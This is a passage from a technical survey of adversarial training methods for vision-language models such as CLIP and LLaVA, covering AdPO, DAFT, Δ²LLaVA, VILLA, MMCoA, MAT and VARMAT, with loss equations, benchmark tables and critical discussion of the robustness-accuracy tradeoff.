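| Ordinary LLaVA training on a robust encoder | Vision encoder | Projection layer and language model | ΔLLaVA |
| Adversarial instruction tuning on top | Vision encoder, then projection layer and language model | Projection layer, in the first stage | Δ²LLaVA |

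Replacing the encoder takes the least compute, and adversarial instruction tuning, in which the attack runs through the language model, takes the most. Wang and colleagues needed 32 A5000 GPUs for about a day and a half to train one such model, even with low-rank adapters to save compute.

### AdPO

FARE and TeCoA train the encoder without a language model. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the encoder, but trains it through a language model with 450 million parameters, then moves the encoder into LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is about 15 times as large.

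AdPO is based on preference optimization, which developers normally use to make a language model favour the answers that people prefer. One update works as follows:

1. Attack an ImageNet image with ten PGD steps at 2/255, using FARE's attack on the embedding.
2. Have the model describe both the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. The first description, $y^+$, counts as preferred and the second, $y^-$, as rejected.
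3. Update the encoder with the sum of a preference loss and a loss on the attacked image.

With $\pi_\theta$ as the model under training and $\pi_0$ as a frozen copy of the original, the preference loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x')}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and β = 0.1. It rewards the model for making the good description of the clean image more likely and the bad description of the attacked image less likely. But a model could lower this loss by replacing one wrong description of the attacked image with another. The second loss therefore rewards the good description on the attacked image:

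$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid y^+_{<t},\, x').$$

The stop-gradient, sg, turns $p_t$ into a fixed weight, so a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets almost none. This is the opposite of Confidence-Aware Weighting, which concentrates on the images the model handles worst. Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy from 73.6% to 70.0% and attacked accuracy from 52.3% to 41.1%, which Liu, Gui and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

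They compared encoders inside LLaVA-1.5, all trained at 2/255:

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

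AdPO lost almost no clean performance and was much more robust than FARE. Some of this gain probably comes simply from training through a language model. Liu, Gui and colleagues also tested what they call direct adversarial training, which they don't describe in detail. It reached 66.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 42.2% under attack. The AdPO figures in that test match those for VQAv2 at 2/255, where FARE reached 34.9% under attack. If the test did use VQAv2, direct training accounts for about 7 of AdPO's 17 points over FARE, but it lost much more clean accuracy than AdPO.

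In a less favourable outside test, Malik and colleagues found that AdPO improved on FARE⁴ but that both remained weak under a stronger attack. The gain over FARE therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the evaluation.

### Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning

The lead authors of PMG-AFT have since developed a method that trains the encoder on captions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add a caption loss to FARE's distance from the original embedding. Their method, DAFT, is close in design to QT-AFT. Its loss for one attacked image $x'$ is

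$$L = \max\!\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'), g(t^-)) - \cos(f_\theta(x'), g(t^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the other caption in the batch most similar to the attacked image. If the image's similarity is 0.25 to $t^+$ and 0.15 to $t^-$, the caption part of the loss is 0.15 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.10. This part is zero only when the similarity to $t^+$ is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity to $t^-$. The attack maximizes the whole loss.

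Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained every method on COCO images at 4/255, then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5. These are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets:

| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, 4/255 | VQA, clean | VQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
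| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

DAFT scored 2.1 points higher than FARE on captioning under attack and 1.9 points lower on clean captioning, so it mostly traded clean performance for robustness. It also had an advantage on COCO, because it was the only method in the table to train on COCO's captions. At 4/255 it beat FARE by 2.9 points on COCO but only 1.2 on Flickr30k, the other captioning dataset.

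In the ablation, replacing captions with class names lowered the average captioning score under attack at 2/255 from 41.5 to 26.3. FARE's distance alone scored 39.2, so adding captions helped only a little, while adding class names lowered the score considerably.

It is also hard to explain why robustness fell almost to zero in the ablation when $t^-$ was the least similar caption in the batch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the caption loss too easy, so it stops training the model. But FARE's distance should still have made the encoder robust, unless they left it out of that run.

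### Which robust encoders work in LLaVA

FARE, AdPO and DAFT all start from OpenAI's encoder, and FARE and DAFT explicitly penalize moving far from its embeddings. A developer who retrains the projection layer and language model doesn't need that constraint and can use any robust encoder. Training LLaVA for each candidate is expensive, so Malik and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy after a linear mapping to CLIP's embedding space as a cheaper alignment test. They train only the map $W$ from the robust encoder $\phi_r$ to CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$:

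$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)\right].$$

If a linear map from an encoder's features is enough to recover CLIP's abilities under attack, LLaVA's projection layer can probably use those features too. By this test, AdvXL's encoders should work better in LLaVA than encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet.

Malik and colleagues then used several encoders in LLaVA-1.5. The attacked columns are for a strong attack at 8/255, on 500 images per dataset:

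| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP L/14 | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ L/14 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ L/14 | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet-only B/16 | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL H/14 | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL g/14 | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL L/14 without its ImageNet stage | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

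The alignment test ranked the encoders correctly, but the evidence for its predictive power is weak. Only three robust encoders appear in both the published test results and the LLaVA comparison: the two full AdvXL models and the small ImageNet-only one. The best encoders in LLaVA skipped AdvXL's ImageNet stage, and the published test results don't include them.

That ImageNet stage seems to do considerable harm. Malik and colleagues tested AdvXL's H/14 encoder both with and without it:

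| AdvXL H/14 | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ImageNet stage | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| Without ImageNet stage | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs, such as the text on shop signs. Training an encoder to sort images into ImageNet's classes does little to make it preserve writing, and accuracy on TextVQA was only half as high. Without the ImageNet stage, H/14 did about as well as the original CLIP on clean images from both datasets.

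Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training has to use both images and text, and that scaling up image-only training isn't enough. Their results don't quite establish this, because the only encoder they used in LLaVA without any image-text training, B/16, was also the smallest and was trained on the least data. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of images without captions.

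It is also unclear how much of the lead over FARE⁴ comes from retraining LLaVA. The paper calls FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ plug-and-play baselines, but also says every encoder in the comparison went through standard LLaVA training. If so, the lead comes from the encoders alone.

### Δ²LLaVA

Wang and colleagues used ΔCLIP in two ways. Ordinary LLaVA training on top of it gave ΔLLaVA, and adversarial instruction tuning gave Δ²LLaVA. They trained one version of Δ²LLaVA with three PGD steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255, marked here with superscripts. The attacked results come from 500 images per dataset:

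| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Moving from FARE⁴ to ΔCLIP raised VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 by 20.4 points. Adversarial instruction tuning added 2.8 points at the smaller training budget and 11.3 at the larger one, where clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

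The larger budget looks best on VQAv2. On Flickr30k, it lowered the clean score from 80.0 to 66.0 and raised the score at 8/255 only from 44.6 to 45.0. At 4/255, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scored lower than ΔLLaVA on both captioning datasets. Tuning at 4/255 improved scores on all four datasets at both attack budgets and lowered clean scores by at most 3.5 points, so it is the safer choice unless a developer expects large perturbations in question answering.

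ΔLLaVA's clean VQAv2 accuracy of 74.8% appears to beat undefended LLaVA's 71.5%. But for that comparison Wang and colleagues list the L/14 encoder, which takes smaller images than ΔCLIP does. In a separate set of clean tests, they used OpenAI's encoder at 336 pixels, and the undefended model was slightly better:

| Clean test | LLaVA, L/14-336 | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Δ²LLaVA⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
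| VQAv2 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| TextVQA | 46.1% | 45.1% | 44.5% | 38.9% |
| MME-Perception, points | 1,511 | 1,442 | 1,399 | 1,326 |
| POPE, F1 score | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

POPE measures how often a model reports objects that aren't in an image, using questions about whether particular objects are present. Every Δ model did much better on it than LLaVA with FARE⁴, which scored 77.8.

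### Adversarial tuning on robust and ordinary encoders

Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of tuning on two encoders, AdvXL's L/14 without the ImageNet stage and the original CLIP. They used three PGD steps at 4/255 and kept the vision encoder frozen. These are averages over two captioning and four VQA datasets, with the strong attack at 8/255:

| Encoder | LLaVA training | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked |
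|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL L/14 | Ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXL L/14 | Adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Original CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 | about 0 | 36.5% | about 0% |

With the robust encoder, the tuning raised VQA accuracy under attack by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The tradeoff was worse for captioning, where the score under attack rose by 1.9 points and the clean score fell by 4.0. That drop may be understated, because the paper's separate clean scores for the two captioning datasets average 88.8 instead of 92.1.

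The gains agree fairly well with those for Δ²LLaVA⁴, which used the same number of attack steps and the same budget. At 8/255, tuning raised the COCO score by 3.1 in Malik and colleagues' experiments and by 3.4 in Wang and colleagues'. On VQAv2, the gains were 5.2 and 2.8 points, respectively.

On the original CLIP, the tuning nearly halved the clean captioning score and left no robustness. Wang and colleagues also tried it on an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA, and the model collapsed completely. With a frozen, fragile encoder, the attack can still move the image's vectors a long way, so the language model has to learn the right answer from vectors that contain little reliable information about the image. It can lower its loss by relying less on the image and guessing more from the question, which would explain why the clean answers also got worse.

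Adversarial training through a language model doesn't always fail with an ordinary CLIP encoder. In the *AdPO* experiments, direct adversarial training kept 42.2% accuracy under attack. If this training updated the encoder, as AdPO does, the difference may be mainly that the encoder could become robust during training. The training also used a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255.

### Whether to update the vision encoder

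Wang and colleagues and Malik and colleagues disagree about what to do with an encoder that is already robust. LLaVA's usual recipe freezes it. For adversarial tuning, Wang and colleagues instead train it at one twentieth of the base learning rate. Malik and colleagues tried both options:

| Adversarial training in | Attacked captioning, encoder frozen | Attacked captioning, encoder updated |
|---|---|---|
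| Second stage only | 43.5 | 35.1 |
| Both stages | 42.0 | 36.8 |

Updating the encoder improved clean performance slightly but made the model less robust than it had been with no adversarial tuning (41.6). Tuning on a few hundred thousand instruction examples with three attack steps may undo some of the robustness that the encoder gained from billions of attacked images.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a frozen encoder, so their gains show only that a small learning rate does limited harm, not that updating the encoder helps. Malik and colleagues say they used LLaVA's default settings and don't mention a lower rate for the encoder. Until someone compares several learning rates, freezing the encoder is the better-supported choice.

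### Training stages and attack steps

Malik and colleagues also tried attacking the images in LLaVA's first training stage as well as the second. The captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 42.0, while VQA accuracy under attack rose from 30.2% to 30.7%, so the extra compute brought almost no benefit.

The number of PGD steps mattered more for question answering than for captioning:

| PGD steps in training | Attacked captioning | Attacked VQA |
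|---|---|---|
| No adversarial tuning | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2% |
| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8% |

Single-step training didn't collapse here, perhaps because a frozen robust encoder keeps the loss surface smooth. It took about half the compute of three-step training but gave only a third of the VQA gain. Five steps were no better than three, and the small difference could be due to chance.

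### Other open models and commercial models

Almost all of these experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Malik and colleagues also tested their robust encoder in OpenFlamingo, which connects a CLIP encoder to a different language model. On every task, their encoder had a better average of clean and attacked scores than the original CLIP and FARE⁴.

Liu, Gui and colleagues applied AdPO to two newer models whose encoders don't come from CLIP. These are the COCO captioning scores:

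| Model | Original, clean | FARE, clean | AdPO, clean | FARE, attacked | AdPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 124.3 | 118.5 | 124.8 | 61.8 | 78.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 124.5 | 117.4 | 124.4 | 60.5 | 79.3 |

AdPO's lead over FARE here is similar to its lead in LLaVA, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on CLIP. But Liu, Gui and colleagues don't state the attack budget for these results, so the results can't be compared with those for other models.

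Every model trained in these experiments has public weights, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether developers of commercial models train them on attacked images, or how robust those models are.

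## Training against changes to text and to several modalities

The methods described so far mostly train on altered images and unaltered text. An attacker can also change the text, for example by rewording a product description so that it ranks higher in search results. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so developers either swap whole tokens during training or perturb the vectors that represent them.

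### Swapping words and moving embeddings

BERT-Attack is the usual tool for swapping words. It finds the words that most affect the attacked model's output, uses the language model BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, and keeps the most damaging one. Studies of CLIP typically let it change one token and choose from ten candidates. A caption of 12 tokens then has at most 120 altered versions, far fewer than the number of altered images allowed by a limit on pixel changes.

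But swapping a single word can change the meaning. In "a photo of a cat", the word "dog" fits as well as "cat" does, but if the attack makes that swap, the model should no longer match the text with a picture of a cat. Image changes within a pixel budget of 4/255 rarely alter the meaning in this way.

Perturbing embeddings avoids a search over possible text edits. A text model converts each token into a vector, and PGD can move that vector by a small amount. If "cat" has the vector (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest other word, "dog", has (0.8, 0.6), the two are about 0.45 apart, so a ball of radius 0.1 around "cat" contains no other word. A model could therefore withstand every perturbation in that ball and still fail when someone replaces "cat" with a synonym.

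### VILLA

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, used embedding perturbations to improve clean accuracy. They applied their method, VILLA, mainly to UNITER, a transformer that processes an image and a text together. A fixed object detector finds regions in the image and converts each into a feature vector, and UNITER receives these vectors instead of pixels.

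VILLA perturbs either the region features or the word embeddings, one modality at a time. With $z$ as the unaltered vectors and $\delta_m$ as a change to modality $m$ (image or text), the loss is

$$L(z, y) + \sum_{m} \max_{\|\delta_m\| \le \epsilon} L(z + \delta_m, y) + \alpha \sum_{m} \max_{\|\delta_m\| \le \epsilon} L_{\text{KL}}(z + \delta_m, z).$$

The last term of the loss penalizes changed predictions, as TRADES does, but sums the KL divergence in both directions. Training usually runs three attack steps, accumulates the weight gradients from all of them and then updates the weights once. This takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

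VILLA raised accuracy on every task that Gan and colleagues tried, apart from a few secondary scores that fell by up to half a point:

| Task | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering (VQA) | 72.9% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| Choosing an answer and its justification (VCR) | 58.2% | 60.6% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Judging a sentence about two images (NLVR²) | 77.9% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
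| Flickr30k, correct image ranked first | 72.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Perturbing one modality improved accuracy almost as much as perturbing both. On the VCR validation set, the base model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.7% with either text or image perturbations alone, and to 59.8% with both. VILLA probably works by reducing overfitting. When Gan and colleagues applied it to another model, LXMERT, accuracy fell on the training data and rose on the validation data.

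These gains don't show that the model is robust to attacks on its input. The main experiments measure accuracy on clean inputs, and training adds perturbations only after the object detector has run. A small change to the pixels could move the detector's features much further than ε, or change which regions it finds. Higher clean accuracy isn't evidence of robustness either, since in Chopra and colleagues' experiments ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's clean accuracy but gave it no robustness.

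### Multimodal contrastive adversarial training

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP on altered pixels and altered words. Their method, MMCoA, makes an attacked image $x'$ with PGD and an attacked text $t'$ with BERT-Attack, then updates both encoders with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x', t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x, t'),$$

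where $\ell$ is CLIP's contrastive loss for picking the right text for each image. Each term pairs an attacked input with a clean one. Zhou and colleagues argue that pairing an attacked image with an attacked text would give the model no useful guidance.

They used CLIP B/32, ten PGD steps at 1/255 and one-token text attacks for training, and 100 PGD steps at the same budget for testing. These are the results after training and testing on ImageNet:

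| Model | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

TeCoA gives almost no protection against changed words, while MMCoA triples the original CLIP's accuracy under the text attack. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clean and robust accuracy can rise together when the training and test data are similar. The ImageNet result supports this only weakly, because Chopra and colleagues reached 74.9% with ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, MMCoA's clean accuracy was 0.8 to 3.7 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

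The combined attack also seems weak. The original CLIP got more images right under the combined attack (1.8%) than under the image attack alone (0.8%). An attacker who can change both inputs can always leave the text as it is, so a well-optimized combined attack would never do worse than the image attack alone.

A different problem with the text attack is that it probably changes what many of the texts describe. The texts are class descriptions such as "This is a photo of a cat", and BERT-Attack mostly replaces the class name. The original CLIP kept 79.7% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but 13.7% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. With more classes, a replacement word is more likely to leave the description closer to a wrong image.

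The gains shrink on other datasets. On fourteen datasets that weren't used for training, models trained on all of ImageNet averaged 21.9% under both attacks with MMCoA and 20.5% with TeCoA. Clean accuracy on these datasets fell from about 63% for the original CLIP to 53.8% with MMCoA and 53.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, so most of MMCoA's loss probably comes from specializing on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues found that no method made CLIP much more robust on other datasets when only the text was attacked. One possible reason is that the model learns which substitutes BERT-Attack uses for ImageNet's 1,000 class names, which would help little with the names of flowers or aircraft.

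### Image-only, text-only and joint training

Zhou and colleagues also trained CLIP with each half of the MMCoA loss separately, which allows a direct comparison:

| Dataset | Trained on attacked | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Images | 70.2% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Texts | 83.7% | 9.9% | 83.0% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 81.5% | 59.5% | 75.4% | 55.1% |
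| ImageNet | Images | 53.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| ImageNet | Texts | 51.5% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet | Both | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

On ImageNet, training on one modality gave almost no protection against attacks on the other. Joint training was best against image attacks and combined attacks on all four datasets. Text-only training was always best against text attacks, by 0.6 to 9.4 points, so adding attacked images to the training makes the model somewhat less robust to text attacks.

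Joint training helps less against image attacks than the ablation suggests. Training on attacked images alone is essentially TeCoA, but it scored 32.6% under the image attack on ImageNet, compared with 41.5% for the TeCoA model in the main comparison. Zhou and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training length, which may explain the difference. Joint training gains 5.1 points over the tuned TeCoA, compared with 13.9 over the image-only model in the ablation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuned TeCoA is slightly more robust to image attacks than MMCoA.

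### Several captions for each image

A one-word change usually matters less in a full sentence than in a class description. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, studied retrieval, where a model ranks captions for an image or images for a caption. Their multimodal adversarial training (MAT) attacks each image-caption pair in sequence:

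1. BERT-Attack replaces one token to move the caption's embedding as far as possible from the image's.
2. Two steps of PGD at 2/255 make the image less similar to the altered caption.
3. The contrastive loss on the altered image and altered caption updates both encoders.

MAT therefore trains on the pairs that Zhou and colleagues rejected as uninformative. It works well, though neither paper's main results compare the two losses directly.

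The extended version, MAT+, gives each image several captions or each caption several images. A photograph has many correct descriptions, and a model that learns from only one may depend too much on its wording. MAT+ draws a different description each time, so the model also trains on variation that no attack produced.

Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP B/16 on Flickr30k and measured how often a correct caption came first. Co-Attack and SGA both change the image and the caption, and SGA is stronger because it uses several images and captions together. TeCoA-ITR is a version of TeCoA for retrieval that trains both encoders on attacked images:

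| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 41.8% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA-ITR | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 27.5% |
| MAT | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 56.9% | 37.5% |
| MAT+ with human captions | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 45.6% |

MAT is 10 points more robust than TeCoA-ITR under SGA, with about the same clean accuracy and robustness to image attacks. Its clean accuracy is 8.4 points lower than with ordinary training. On the larger COCO dataset, MAT reaches 17.7% under SGA, compared with 9.6% for TeCoA-ITR, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower than TeCoA-ITR's and 10.8 points lower than with ordinary training.

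Against the text attack alone, MAT did worse than ordinary training on Flickr30k (72.2% versus 75.4%), because it started from lower clean accuracy, but better on COCO (42.9% versus 36.9%). TeCoA-ITR did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. Training for robustness to altered images thus somewhat reduced accuracy on reworded captions, and training on altered captions recovered only part of that loss on Flickr30k.

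Waseda and colleagues found that MAT was also more robust than TeCoA-ITR on two models besides CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP, which combine image and text features in a joint network. On COCO, ALBEF's accuracy under SGA was 31.2% with MAT and 14.2% with TeCoA-ITR, while BLIP's was 31.3% with MAT and 20.2% with TeCoA-ITR.

Flickr30k and COCO provide five human captions per image, but the other models in the comparison trained on only the first. MAT+ with human captions therefore partly restores data that the baselines left out. TeCoA-ITR would probably improve with five captions too, so the fair comparison for MAT is the one in which every method trained on one caption per image.

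Other sources of variety helped less than human captions, which raised accuracy under SGA by 8.1 points on Flickr30k and 3.6 on COCO. Captions from a multimodal language model raised it by 2.8 and 1.2 points. Images generated from the caption alone raised it by 0.4 points on Flickr30k and lowered it by 0.5 on COCO, while generated variations of the original photograph raised it by 1.8 and 1.1. Waseda and colleagues found that an added caption or image helps when it matches the image or caption it is paired with, differs from the original and still resembles the rest of the data, which generated images often fail to do.

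Training on altered text helps little when the attacker can only change the image. In image captioning with BLIP, MAT scored 74.4 CIDEr under attack, compared with 77.8 for FARE. MAT+ with human captions reached 83.6, so the extra captions helped in this test, although the text attack used in training apparently didn't.

### Aligning groups of images and prompts

In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues also use variations of each input, but align them as a group. Their method creates several augmented versions of each image. For each class, it uses the original prompt and 20 similarly worded ones, such as "This is a picture of a lion". It also uses prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "This is not a photo of a lion".

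The embeddings in a group form a covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. The method then computes

$$\psi(\Sigma) = I - (I - \Sigma)^{\eta}, \qquad d^2(\Sigma, \Sigma') = \|\psi(\Sigma) - \psi(\Sigma')\|_F^2.$$

The function ψ keeps the main directions of a group and suppresses the rest. With η = 10, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.999, while one with 0.01 gets 0.096. The result approximates the subspace that the main directions span and avoids the slower decomposition needed to compute it exactly. The distance $d^2$ is small when two groups have similar main directions.

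The model predicts the class whose prompts are closest to the image's group by this distance. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_X,\; \|\delta_T\|_\infty \le \epsilon_T} L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\Omega\right],$$

where θ contains only the vision encoder's weights and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss. The term Ω pulls the attacked groups towards the clean ones, including groups from the intermediate steps of the attack. One pixel perturbation $\delta_X$ applies to an image and all its augmented versions, which takes less compute than attacking each version separately.

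The text perturbation $\delta_T$ changes only the embeddings of the context words, such as "This is a photo of a", and leaves the class name intact. This avoids the problem in MMCoA, where class names change meaning. But because the text encoder isn't trained, the altered prompts can make only the vision encoder more robust.

Dong and colleagues mainly test attacks on images, across fifteen datasets, because people who deploy a classifier can keep attackers from accessing its class prompts. They test text and combined attacks separately. On ImageNet, as the perturbation budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255, TeCoA lost accuracy faster on augmented images than on ordinary ones, even though it had been trained on augmented images. The gap between the two kinds of images stayed smaller with subspace alignment.

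They also argue that aligning two subspaces aligns every sample that could lie on them, including ones not in the dataset. This claim is too strong, because matching subspaces doesn't determine where each image's embedding lies. A subspace contains the negative of every vector in it, and ψ gives the same result if all the embeddings in a group change sign. Most points in a subspace also correspond to no real image.

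### VARMAT and other kinds of data

Attacking every modality equally may waste effort if the model is much more sensitive to some than others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, measure this sensitivity and use it in training. Their method, VARMAT, perturbs encoded features, with a budget for each modality proportional to the length of its feature vector $x_m$. To a first approximation, an attack of strength λ raises the loss by

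$$\Delta L = \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\, \|x_m\|,$$

where the weights $w_m$ divide the budget between modalities and add up to 1. The product of the two norms measures how vulnerable a modality is.

Suppose this product is 2 for audio and 6 for text, and λ = 0.1. Splitting the budget evenly raises the loss by 0.4. Splitting it in proportion to vulnerability, with weights of 0.25 for audio and 0.75 for text, raises the loss by 0.5, and putting it all on text raises the loss by 0.6. A temperature setting lets the attacker choose any split between an even one and one that puts the whole budget on a single modality.

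VARMAT uses these weights only for the attack, because shifting budgets could destabilize fast single-step training methods. During training, it instead adds a penalty of $\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$, which is largest for the modalities with the largest gradients. The penalty leaves out $\|x_m\|$ because the model could otherwise reduce it by shrinking its features toward zero.

This choice may create the opposite loophole. If the model doubles a modality's features and halves the weights applied to them, the gradient and the penalty both halve. But the attacker's budget doubles with the features, so the attack does as much damage as before.

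Zhang and colleagues tested VARMAT on three datasets with HighMMT, a model that accepts many kinds of data. The datasets include CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY, which are used to recognize sentiment and humour respectively, and both combine transcripts with audio and video of people speaking. The paper reports that robustness improved by 12.7%, 22.2% and 11.2%. As with VILLA, the perturbations apply to features, so the results don't show that the model would withstand altered sound recordings or video frames.

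## Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy in almost every experiment on CLIP. The loss was perhaps five points on ImageNet for ΔCLIP and about 20 points on unfamiliar datasets for TeCoA. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some argue that classifiers get part of their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, so no training method can avoid the loss. Others argue that accurate and robust classifiers exist, but current methods don't find them because they have too little data or generalize badly. Fine-tuning can also lower the accuracy of a pre-trained model such as CLIP by overwriting what it had learned.

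### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset on which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is random with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small, so it predicts the label only weakly.

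With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label with 51.2% accuracy. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training relies on the weak features because together they are more accurate than the first feature, which is right 95% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving all the weak features against the label shifts their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

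No cleverer classifier can combine the two advantages. Consider an input whose first feature is +1 but whose weak features point to −1. It could be an unaltered input with the label −1 and a misleading first feature, or an input with the label +1 whose weak features the attacker has shifted. These look identical, so any answer is wrong for one of them. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common, since the first feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points:

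| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

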